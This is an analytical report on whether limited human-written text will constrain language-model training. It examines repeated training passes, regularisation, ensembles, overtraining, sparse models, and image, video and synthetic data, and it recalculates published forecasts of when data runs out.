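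Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues made that comparison in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), training more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they trained models of the same size on the same total number of tokens, using a single pass over a large dataset for some and several passes over part of it for others. They then measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, on text not used in training.

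A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. Scores on 19 language tasks didn't differ significantly up to about four passes, then began to fall. With 44 passes, the loss started to rise midway through training.

### The formula for effective data

Muennighoff and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

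D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. The formula assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, and adds up their values. The constant R* sets how quickly the value falls. Fitting the formula to 182 training runs gave R* = 15.39. At that value, a few repeats count almost as much as fresh text, but the total can never exceed 1 + R* (about 16.4) times the distinct text.

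Four passes mean three repeats, so each distinct token is worth

1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) ≈ 3.7

fresh tokens. Sixteen passes make it worth 10.6, and 40 passes 15.2. The fourth pass is worth 85% as much as a pass over fresh text, the sixteenth 39% and the fortieth 8%. In the 2025 journal version, Muennighoff and colleagues label 40 passes as the point where repeating becomes worthless.

By this formula, the multiplier of 3 to 5 in the 2024 forecast corresponds to between three and six passes. Villalobos and colleagues chose that multiplier from a range that went up to 15, which would take 38 passes.

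That range, 3 to 15, probably comes from two versions of the fit. The formula Muennighoff and colleagues published, with an R* of 15.4, lets both repeated tokens and the extra parameters of models too large for their text lose value. When the researchers let only repeated tokens lose value, R* fell to 2.9. The limit on the multiplier is one higher than R* in each case, because the first pass also counts. In a third version, the researchers added up the shrinking values exactly instead of using the exponential approximation. The table shows how many fresh tokens each distinct token is worth under the three versions.

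| Passes | Published formula | Only text loses value | Exact sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 3.9 | 14.8 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 3.9 | 32.9 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 3.9 | 96 |

The exact sum fits the runs slightly better than the published formula, explaining 81% of the variation in loss compared with 78%. The version with the lowest limit explains 74%. So the experiments determine the value of four passes fairly well but constrain the value of 40 very little.

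Even the value of four passes is less certain than a 0.5% difference in loss suggests. Most of the loss comes from the inherent unpredictability of language, and more text reduces only a small part of the loss. In the loss formula that Muennighoff and colleagues used, a 0.5% gap at that scale corresponds to about 17% less text. Four passes over a token would then be worth about 3.3 fresh tokens instead of 3.7, which is still inside the range the forecast used.

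The published formula also can't show repetition making a model worse. When fitting it, Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the runs in which extra passes or parameters increased the loss, reasoning that a developer can stop training earlier or use a smaller model. That is reasonable for estimating a stock of data, but it doesn't establish when a developer should stop. In one of their own tests, a model with 146 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens did best with 59 passes.

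### Getting more from each pass

Repetition eventually does harm because the model starts to memorise its training text. Learning which name follows a particular sentence can reduce the model's error on that document, but it doesn't help the model predict others. This is called overfitting, and methods that counter it are called regularisation.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They started with 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual training settings, extra passes and extra parameters each eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

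Their first remedy was weight decay, a standard form of regularisation that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Patterns that occur in many documents survive the shrinking because training keeps reinforcing them, while a detail from one document is reinforced only once per pass and fades in between. Developers usually set the strength of weight decay to 0.1, but the best setting for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times as strong. In the 2026 conference version, Kim and colleagues report that raising weight decay above the usual setting increased the best number of passes from eight to 16 for their two smaller models and from four to eight for their two larger ones. Larger models also now kept doing better, even at 140 times the compute-optimal size.

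The second remedy was to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same text and average their predictions. The models differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they process the text, but they still memorise different accidental patterns, and the resulting errors partly cancel out in the average. Kim and colleagues also cite a theory that a single model tends to learn only one of several useful clues to the right answer, while separately trained models learn different ones. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than the researchers predicted for a single regularised model of any size. Models in an ensemble also did best with about twice as many passes through the text and half as much weight decay as a model used alone, because averaging removes some of the overfitting.

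To express these gains as data, Kim and colleagues estimated how much text the usual method would need to reach the same loss:

- Their best single model, with 1.4 billion parameters, was worth 2.09 times as much text.
- An ensemble of five such models was worth 3.75 times as much.
- An unlimited number of unlimitedly large models would be worth 5.17 times as much.

The last figure, which appears in the paper's abstract, is an extrapolation. All three are measured against a method that already makes several passes over the same text, so they are in addition to the gain from ordinary repetition.

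An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every request. Kim and colleagues therefore had an ensemble of eight models generate text, and trained a single new model on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best other single model of the same size. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over that other model.

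The largest multiplier, 17.5, came from continuing to train an existing model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained with the original settings on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. With those settings and only 4 billion tokens, a single model scored 30.6%. Using smaller batches (the chunks of text a model processes between adjustments) raised the score to 34.5%, repeated passes added 1.3 points, and the ensemble added another 4.8. Part of the 17.5 therefore reflects better settings that the comparison model didn't get, and only a small part comes from repetition. It would be a mistake to apply this multiplier to a forecast for general web text.

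### What the 2026 experiments corrected

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, replaced the 2023 formula with one in which repetition can do harm. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their formula is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

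E is the error that no model can avoid, the second term is the error from having too few parameters (N), and the third is the error from having too little text. Repeated tokens count as much as new ones in the third term. The last term is a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per distinct token. The other letters are fitted constants.

The new formulas fit much better, including on the data from 2023. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on a more strictly filtered dataset, formulas based on effective data explained about 63% of the variation among runs with several passes, while the new formulas explained 95% to 99%.

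The choice of formula affects how a developer should train. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2023 formula calls for 950 million parameters and seven passes, while a fuller version of the new one calls for 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The second model reached a perplexity of 17.7, better than the first model's 19.3. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the single-pass part of the 2023 formula, which Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted to data from the Chinchilla study rather than their own runs. It explained only 71% of the variation in their own single-pass runs, and refitting it to those runs raised this to 99%. The constant of 15.4 is also doubtful, because they had fitted it on top of the poorly fitting part.

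Lovelace and colleagues also confirmed that strong weight decay helps, cutting the overfitting penalty by about 70%. With 250 million tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP, their formula gave an optimum of two passes under the usual weight decay and six under the strong setting, and the six-pass model was clearly better. The best number of passes thus depends on model size, available compute and regularisation, so a forecaster can't treat it as a fixed property of text.

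Hiding some of the training text also helps, though less than earlier comparisons suggested. Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, and *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argued that they make better use of repeated text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the advantage with 100 million tokens and the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42, so most of the advantage had come from comparing diffusion models with poorly regularised ordinary ones.

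Xu and colleagues then trained ordinary models on both the original text and copies with some tokens hidden. Adding the copies reduced the loss at every size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, even with strong weight decay. They estimate that, for datasets of 200 million to 400 million tokens, this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text, but the model has to process each passage twice.

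Batch size mattered more. Developers like large batches because many chips can share the work on each one. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that smaller batches work better for repeated text, probably because they make each adjustment noisier, which makes memorising harder. She trained models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 3 billion distinct tokens. With 1 billion tokens, the best batch had 64 passages, while public models of similar size have used 512 to 2,048. Tuning the batch size raised the best number of passes from eight to 20 for the largest model and from 40 to 112 for the smallest. Cutting the documents into new passages for every pass, along with two changes to the parameters that represent tokens, raised these numbers to 32 and 240.

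Min also compared repetition with fresh text. Before those last improvements, the best repeated training on 1 billion tokens matched a single pass over 6 to 8 billion tokens when both used small batches. It matched a single pass over about 16 billion tokens when that pass used large batches, but some of that advantage comes from the batch size. The multiplier of 6 to 8 is the most useful of the new figures for a forecaster, because it measures the whole gain over a single pass and comes from an actual training run instead of a limit.

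Some researchers have tried to stretch scarce text by first training a model on artificial data, such as nested brackets or grids of symbols that change according to simple rules. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that this never beat ordinary training with the same total compute. With 100 million tokens of natural text, repeated passes over it gave a lower loss than any of the artificial datasets. Artificial data helped when it came with extra compute, but only when natural text was scarce, and the benefit had disappeared by 1 billion tokens of natural text. They also traced an earlier reported gain of about 5% to poorly chosen starting values for the parameters.

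*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on paraphrases works better than repeating the original text for small models with little text, while repetition works better for larger models with more text.

### From a few billion tokens to 100 trillion

The 2024 estimate includes 100 trillion tokens of filtered web text. That is over 2,000 times the 44 billion tokens in the best-known four-pass experiment, 33,000 times the size of Min's largest dataset, and 60,000 times the 1.6 billion tokens in the largest dataset Kim and colleagues used.

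Kim and colleagues expect their gains to persist with more text. They fitted a curve of the form

loss = E + A/D^α

to each training method, with D as the number of distinct tokens, and got similar values of α (0.23 to 0.24) and of the minimum loss E (1.89 to 1.96) for all of them. If α and E were identical, the advantage of one method over another would be the same multiple of data at every scale. But the small differences matter a great deal at 100 trillion tokens. Continuing the curve for the usual method that far leaves its loss only about 0.08 above the minimum, while the fitted minimums themselves differ by up to 0.07. The curves therefore can't show whether a fivefold gain would survive.

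The 2023 formula gives the same multiplier for any amount of text, but the newer ones suggest that the best number of passes falls as models and datasets grow together. In the simple formula from Lovelace and colleagues, if parameters and tokens grow in proportion, the penalty for each repeat stays the same but the benefit shrinks, because a larger dataset leaves less to gain. With the 2023 paper's exponent, β = 0.35, going from 3 billion to 100 trillion tokens cuts the best number of passes about 15-fold.

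Min's results suggest a smaller fall. She summarised them with

passes = 37.6 × N^−0.70 × U^0.51

where N and U are in billions, and the result is the number of passes that brings the loss very close to its minimum. Going from 3 billion to 100 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter cuts the number about sevenfold, to 35. Min warns that such extrapolations are only illustrative. Still, 35 passes is well above the three to six behind the 2024 forecast, so the forecast's multiplier of 3 to 5 looks cautious, and one of 6 to 8 seems plausible. Nothing tested near this scale supports 15 or more.

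The table applies the multipliers to a stock of 100 trillion tokens, with demand again starting at 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and growing 2.4-fold a year. The ensemble rows assume that the gains multiply the value of four passes, the best number of passes for Kim and colleagues' baseline model.

| Assumption | Multiplier | Effective stock (trillion tokens) | Text runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1 | 100 | 2026.6 |
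| Four passes, 2023 formula | 3.7 | 373 | 2028.1 |
| 16 passes, 2023 formula | 10.6 | 1,058 | 2029.3 |
| 40 passes, 2023 formula | 15.2 | 1,517 | 2029.7 |
| Min, small batches for both | 6 to 8 | 600 to 800 | 2028.7 to 2029.0 |
| Min, compared with large batches | 16 | 1,600 | 2029.8 |
| Four passes and five-model ensemble | 14.0 | 1,397 | 2029.6 |
| Four passes and unlimited ensemble | 19.3 | 1,926 | 2030.0 |
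| Continued training on mathematics | 17.5 | 1,750 | 2029.9 |

In the most optimistic row, training data runs out less than two years later than it would with four ordinary passes. Training on partly hidden text, if equivalent to having 1.3 times as much data, would add about four months.

### The price in compute

If the model stays the same size, 40 passes cost 40 times as much as one. If the developer also enlarges the model to keep 20 tokens processed per parameter, the cost grows with the square of the number of passes. For 100 trillion distinct tokens, the two cases come to:

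| Passes | FLOP with 5 trillion parameters | FLOP if parameters grow too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.8 × 10²⁸ |
| 16 | 4.8 × 10²⁸ | 7.7 × 10²⁹ |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.8 × 10³⁰ |

If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year from today's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, developers would have enough compute for 40 passes with the smaller model in about three and a half years, and with the larger one in nearly six. A forecaster who assumes that many passes may therefore find that compute limits training before text does.

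Ensembles take even more compute. The five-model ensemble that performed as well as a model trained on 3.75 times the data had 700 times as many parameters in total as is compute-optimal for 200 million tokens. Each model made about 16 passes over the data, so training the ensemble took some 11,000 times the compute of a single pass with a compute-optimal model. An ensemble scaled in the same proportions to 100 trillion tokens would take over 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. A developer could use a smaller ensemble but would lose some of the gain.

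Small batches lengthen training because they require more steps, and each step has to finish before the next can start. Min considered a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens. Her fit implies 214 passes over the data, or about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than twice the compute of the largest current runs. But those passes would require 340 million consecutive steps, which would take 22.6 years on 6,144 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Even with eight times as many chips to speed up each step, training would take about six years.

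Developers with a deadline would have to use larger batches and accept a smaller gain. In Min's experiments with 1.5 billion parameters and 1 billion tokens, training with batches eight times the best size took about a ninth as many steps and kept roughly half the improvement.

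## Can cheaper models use up text sooner?

Extra passes over the same text save text but use more compute. Developers also make the opposite trade by building models that need less compute to run, either because they are small or because they use only a few of their parameters at a time. For the same training compute, both kinds use more text.

### Smaller models, more text

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter leaves out what developers pay each time someone uses the model: about 2 operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, compared with 6 for every training token. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the model that reaches a given loss at the lowest total cost,

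6ND + 2NT

where T is the number of tokens the model will process for its users. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens. The cheapest choice is a model with 13.6 billion parameters trained on 2.84 times as much text. Training it takes 29% more compute, but running it takes less than half as much, and they estimate that the total falls by 28%.

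The saving in money can be much larger than the saving in operations, because chips run far below their peak speed when a model generates text one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips run at 1% of peak speed when generating text and 50% when training. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters takes only 1.3% more operations than the model of equal quality that needs the fewest, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest model of that quality.

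Overtraining means training a model on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. Training on D tokens at k tokens per parameter takes 6D²/k compute, so with compute fixed, the text needed grows as the square root of k. Training at five times the optimal ratio takes about 2.2 times as much text, and training at a hundred times the ratio takes ten times as much.

Overtraining also wastes training compute. By the Chinchilla study's loss formula, a compute-optimal model could match a fivefold overtrained model with 18% less compute, and a hundredfold overtrained model with 80% less. The real waste is probably greater. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that they kept improving, but more slowly than predicted by formulas fitted to ordinary token-to-parameter ratios.

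The waste is easier to accept in a small model that many people will use than in a developer's largest run. Meta trained both of its first Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. The one with 8 billion parameters was overtrained almost 100-fold and the one with 70 billion about 11-fold. Llama 3.1 405B, three months later, had only about twice the Chinchilla ratio. A table of open models from Epoch AI, which ends in July 2025, includes these:

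| Model | Release | Parameters used per token (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 | 15 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 39 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 | 29 | 235 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 73 | 18 | 248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (sparse) | December 2024 | 37 | 14.8 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 (sparse) | July 2025 | 32 | 15.5 | 484 |
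| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 | 14 | 438 |

Mistral Large 2 is an exception to the pattern. It used more than half the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B but had six times the ratio of training tokens to parameters. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, this ratio has grown 3.1-fold a year in open models since 2022. If training compute grows fivefold a year, datasets should grow 3.9-fold a year (√(5 × 3.1)), which is close to Epoch AI's higher estimate of 3.7-fold for language datasets.

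### How much sooner text runs out

In one version of their 2024 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues assumed fivefold overtraining from 2025 onwards. Under that assumption, text runs out in 2027 instead of 2028, with a training run of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁸. It runs out a year earlier because the same text supports a fifth as much compute, and training compute grows about fivefold a year. However, a fifth of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is 10²⁸, and the published figure of 6 × 10²⁷ corresponds to a stock of 316 trillion tokens instead of 400 trillion.

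They also modelled a developer who divides a fixed compute budget between training and serving users to maximize profit. Demand rises with the model's quality and falls with its price. When demand responds only weakly to price, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is close to Chinchilla's. When a 1% price rise cuts demand by 2%, fivefold overtraining is best. In their most extreme case, where customers respond strongly to both price and quality, the best overtraining reaches about 100-fold at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and text runs out in 2025.

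That case implies a dataset of about 130 trillion tokens for a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens with nearly that much compute. The profit model also ignores the cost of gathering data, which would matter most in a scenario that needs this much data.

Running out of text earlier doesn't mean that progress stops earlier. A developer who has used all the text at five times the optimal ratio can keep the dataset fixed and make the next model larger. Training compute can then grow fivefold before the ratio falls to the optimum, which makes up for the year lost to overtraining.

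### Why sparse models take more text

An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters to process every token, while a sparse model uses only some of them. The usual sparse design is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Training compute is then 6 times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. The idle parameters take up memory but add almost no computation.

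A compute-optimal model balances the error from having too few parameters against the error from having too little text. Idle parameters reduce the first error with almost no extra compute, so the best balance shifts compute from active parameters to text. Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple tested this in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), using 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP and models with up to 98% of their experts idle. At every compute budget, the optimal model had a lower loss, more total parameters and fewer active parameters when it was sparser. With fewer active parameters, the same compute could process more tokens.

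Very small models show the same need for text. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), sparse models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense ones when both trained on 200 million tokens, the Chinchilla amount, but better when both trained on 4 billion.

At fixed compute, however, the amount of text needed grows only with the square root of the ratio of tokens to active parameters. Halving the active parameters doubles the tokens and so quadruples the ratio. A sixfold increase in the ratio therefore takes only √6, or about 2.4, times as much text.

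A sparse model doesn't need more text to reach a given quality. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense one with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. With sparse models, text therefore runs out at a lower level of compute, but the models trained by then aren't necessarily less capable. Text use rises if developers spend the saved compute on a better model, as they usually have.

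### The "Slowdown After 2028" forecast

In the LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) used the Apple experiments to argue that sparse models would make text run short sooner. He started from 40 tokens per parameter, the ratio Meta found optimal for dense models trained on its own data at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He read from a graph in the Apple paper that the optimal ratio is about three times as high when one expert in eight is active, and six times as high when one in 32 is. This gave him 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

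He expected a data centre in Abilene, Texas, to make runs of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP possible in 2026. At 240 tokens per active parameter, such a run needs

√(240 × 4 × 10²⁷ / 6) = 400 trillion tokens

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion tokens. The largest disclosed datasets at the time were 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Five passes over a dataset of that size would supply up to 200 trillion tokens, half of what the 2026 run needs. He thought the later run might have to repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times, and that developers would probably use the compute for other things, such as training on video.

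The table repeats his calculation with other assumptions. The row for Ludziejewski and colleagues applies their smallest multiplier to Meta's ratio, and the row for Tian and colleagues extends their own formula for sparse models.

| Assumption | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens for 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (trillions) | Tokens for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Chinchilla ratio | 20 | 115 | 408 |
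| Dense, Meta's ratio | 40 | 163 | 577 |
| Sparse, Tian and colleagues | 47 to 49 | 181 | 623 |
| Sparse, Ludziejewski and colleagues | 95 | 252 | 891 |
| Sparse, one expert in 8 active | 120 | 283 | 1,000 |
| Sparse, one expert in 32 active | 240 | 400 | 1,414 |

The multipliers of three and six are the weakest step in Nesov's estimate. Abnar and colleagues don't state them in their text, and their largest runs used one four-millionth of the compute in Nesov's 2026 run. Studies disagree about how the multipliers change between those scales. Abnar and colleagues found that the best number of active parameters falls faster with sparsity as compute grows, which would make the multipliers larger. Tian and colleagues also found that the difference in text use between sparse and dense models grows with compute. At 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the top of their range, their sparse design used 1.6 times as much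 text as a dense model, and extending their formulas to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP gives 2.7 times. But their formulas imply less than half of Nesov's 400 trillion tokens, because their best ratio of tokens to parameters for dense models falls as compute grows, while he kept it at 40.

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, found that the gap narrows as compute grows. With 32 experts, the best ratio of tokens to parameters was 6.5 times the dense one at 10²⁰ FLOP, 4 times at 10²¹ and 2.4 times at 10²². If that trend continued, the difference would disappear before 10²⁴ FLOP. But their best dense models had only about 5 tokens per parameter, far from Chinchilla's 20. They also trained no model with more than 2.7 billion active parameters, so their figures for 10²² FLOP are extrapolations. Nobody has published a measurement of the multiplier near the size of a frontier run.

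Nesov's assumption about sparsity has held up better. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and Microsoft AI (2026) reports 35 billion out of a trillion for its model MAI-Thinking-1. The high ratios of tokens to active parameters for sparse models in the first table may therefore be close to optimal. Kimi K2 was trained on 484 tokens per active parameter, which is 24 times the Chinchilla ratio but only twice Nesov's 240.

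Hardware limits how sparse developers can make their models. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), working at Amazon, confirmed that sparser models do better when one counts only the operations a model requires, but real chips also spend time moving data between experts. For a small cluster running for five days, they calculated that designs with more than 96% of their parameters idle could not complete the planned computation in time, and that the best design was not the sparsest they considered. Nesov assumed that chips would reach 40% of their peak speed whatever the design, so his estimate may be too high for very sparse models.

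His estimate of supply, however, is lower than the 2024 forecast's. He counted text that developers had already collected, while Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much usable text exists. Their effective stock of about 395 trillion tokens almost exactly covers his 2026 run. With that stock, using his ratio of 240 instead of 20 means that text runs out at one-twelfth the compute, about a year and a half earlier, in late 2026.

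### What a shortage would cost

A developer with too little text for the best ratio of text to parameters can use a lower one. Quality falls only slightly at first, because a model slightly larger or smaller than the optimum does almost as well. By the Chinchilla loss formula, halving the text and doubling the active parameters reduces quality as much as losing 14% of the compute. Using a quarter of the text and four times the active parameters is equivalent to losing 43%.

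The same formula can roughly estimate the effective compute lost to Nesov's shortage. If a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would ideally use 1,414 trillion tokens but only 395 trillion are available, the result is as good as an ideal run with 38% less compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers make up that difference in under four months. With only 200 trillion tokens, the loss is 66%, or about eight months of growth. These figures assume that sparse models respond to a shortage of text as dense ones do and that an effective token is as good as a fresh one. The loss would keep rising in later years if compute grew and the stock of text did not.

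Developers short of text could also make their models less sparse, though the models would then use more compute. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that, with a fixed dataset of 125 billion tokens, reasoning gets worse beyond a certain sparsity, partly because each expert sees too little text. The paper suggests that larger datasets could make sparser designs worthwhile.

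## How much could images, video and machine-generated text add?

Developers can also train on images, video and machine-generated text, but estimates of how much these could add vary far more than estimates of the gains from filtering human-written text less strictly or training on it repeatedly. In its August 2024 study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI estimated that the data available for one training run in 2030 would be equivalent to 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens of text, images and video. That would support runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a wider range than the study gave for power, chips or latency.

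Compute grows with the square of the data, so a fiftyfold range in tokens becomes a 2,500-fold range in FLOP. The published FLOP figures differ by even more, a factor of about 3,300. They fit a slightly different range in the body of the study, 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens, and rounding accounts for the rest of the difference.

### How many tokens is a picture worth?

Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of video and perhaps 10 trillion images. The video figure comes mainly from YouTube, where 14 billion videos averaging 615 seconds total 8.6 trillion seconds. The image figure comes from the number of photographs people take, roughly 1 trillion a year, so it probably includes many that nobody has put online.

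Adding images and video to a stock of text requires converting them to an equivalent number of text tokens. Epoch AI's central guess was 22 for each image or second of video. It based this on an image encoder that represents a picture with 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 2¹¹ entries. Each of these tokens can carry 11 bits, while a text token, from a vocabulary of about 2¹⁶ entries, can carry about 16, so a picture is equivalent to 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens. At that rate, 20 trillion images and seconds of video come to 440 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion.

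Other encoders give very different rates. In June 2024, OpenAI charged users of GPT-4o for 255 tokens per 512-by-512-pixel picture. Chameleon, a model that handles both text and images, uses 1,024 tokens for a picture of that size. Epoch AI settled on a range of 2 to 290 and called it extremely rough.

The high end of the 2030 range comes with a worked example. It assumes 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 40 trillion images and seconds of video, at 100 tokens each. The stock doubles by 2030, filtering removes 80% of it, and developers make ten passes over the rest:

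(2,000 trillion + 40 trillion × 100) × 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 24,000 trillion tokens

Epoch AI's example puts the total at about 20 quadrillion tokens. Visual data makes up two thirds of that, and the total would be 11.5 quadrillion if each image counted as 22 tokens. The example also treats ten passes over the data as a tenfold gain, while under the 2023 formula for repeated text they are worth 7.8 passes over fresh data.

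The table below starts from Epoch AI's central figures: 500 trillion tokens of text, 20 trillion images and seconds of video at 22 tokens each, and 50% growth by 2030. Keeping a fifth of the data and training on it five times leaves the total unchanged. Apart from the baseline row and the last row, each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Effective stock in 2030 (trillion tokens) | Largest run (FLOP) |
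|---|---|---|
| Text only | 750 | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |
| Central figures | 1,410 | 6.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 2 tokens per image or second | 810 | 2.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 100 tokens per image or second | 3,750 | 4.2 × 10³⁰ |
| 290 tokens per image or second | 9,450 | 2.7 × 10³¹ |
| 1,024 tokens, as in Chameleon | 31,470 | 3.0 × 10³² |
| Twice as many images and seconds | 2,070 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Four times as much text | 3,660 | 4.0 × 10³⁰ |
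| Ten passes instead of five | 2,820 | 2.4 × 10³⁰ |
| High-end example | 24,000 | 1.7 × 10³² |

Raising the exchange rate from 2 to 290 multiplies the estimated data by 12 and the estimated compute by 136. Switching to the rate used by Chameleon, a real model, is enough alone to push the estimate above the top of the published range.

The estimate also depends on picture size. The encoder behind the figure of 22 tokens per picture works on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, which have a quarter as many pixels as those in the GPT-4o and Chameleon examples. At the same rate per pixel, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels would take 88 tokens, and the estimated visual stock would be four times as large. A better encoder lowers the estimate because it stores each picture in fewer tokens, although a model might learn just as much from the same pictures.

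Epoch AI also wrote that images and video might each contribute as much as text, tripling the data and allowing training runs about ten times as large. At its central rate, however, they would add only 440 trillion tokens to the 500 trillion from text, which gives less than twice the data and about 3.5 times the compute. Tripling the data would require 50 tokens per image or second of video. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, suggests that such data might increase the stock tenfold or more. With the same counts of images and video, a tenfold increase would require about 225 tokens per image or second.

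Sound adds little under any of these assumptions. Epoch AI estimated that public audio comes to at most 1 trillion seconds, or 50 trillion to 100 trillion tokens.

### Does visual data improve language ability?

All these totals treat a token of video as equal to a token of text. For a forecast of language ability, that is justified only if training on visual data makes models better at language, and Epoch AI found little research on the question. It cited evidence that models trained on both speech and text can outperform models trained on either alone, and that the advantage may grow with scale. But speech is already language, so this is weak evidence about images.

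Transcripts are a more certain source of training data. Epoch AI estimates that a second of speech holds 2 to 13 tokens. If someone were talking throughout all 10 trillion seconds of video, the transcripts would contain 20 trillion to 130 trillion tokens before filtering, at most about a quarter of the text on the indexed web.

Developers have so far used images as a supplement, making up 10% to 40% of the training data in the multimodal models that Epoch AI looked at. If developers kept to 40%, 500 trillion tokens of text would go with 333 trillion tokens of images, and the largest run would be 2.8 times as large as with text alone. The high-end example needs a mixture that is two-thirds visual.

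Developers may want to go that far for other reasons, such as building assistants that can operate a web browser. *AI in 2030* expects much more training on images and video in the near term, partly because models were still worse at answering questions about pictures than about text, but leaves open whether developers would continue after that. For language ability, the rows near the top of the table have better support. If visual tokens were as good as text and demand grew 2.4-fold a year, tripling the stock would delay its exhaustion by 1.3 years, and a tenfold increase would delay it by 2.6 years.

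### Generating and checking

Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its range because the evidence was mixed. It still thought such data might remove the limit altogether, mainly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, a model can write a hundred versions of a program, and a computer can test each one and keep those that pass. Those programs may be better than what the model usually writes, so a new model can learn from them.

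Epoch AI estimated the cost for a model with N parameters that writes all the training text for a successor trained with ten times the compute. Under the 20-to-one rule, the successor has √10 times as many parameters, and training it on one token takes

6 × √10 × N ≈ 19N operations

Generating a token normally takes 2N. Epoch AI assumed that the older model would use ten times as much, or 20N, by reasoning step by step. Generating the text therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, which doubles the total. If compute grows fivefold a year, this doubling delays developers by about five months.

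The estimate for machine-generated text assumes that using ten times as much computation per answer makes a model's output as good as that of a model trained with ten times the compute. Epoch AI had found a gain of that size when models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but good answers to questions aren't necessarily good training text. Epoch AI called the estimate very speculative and noted that such gains usually level off after a 10- to 100-fold increase in computation.

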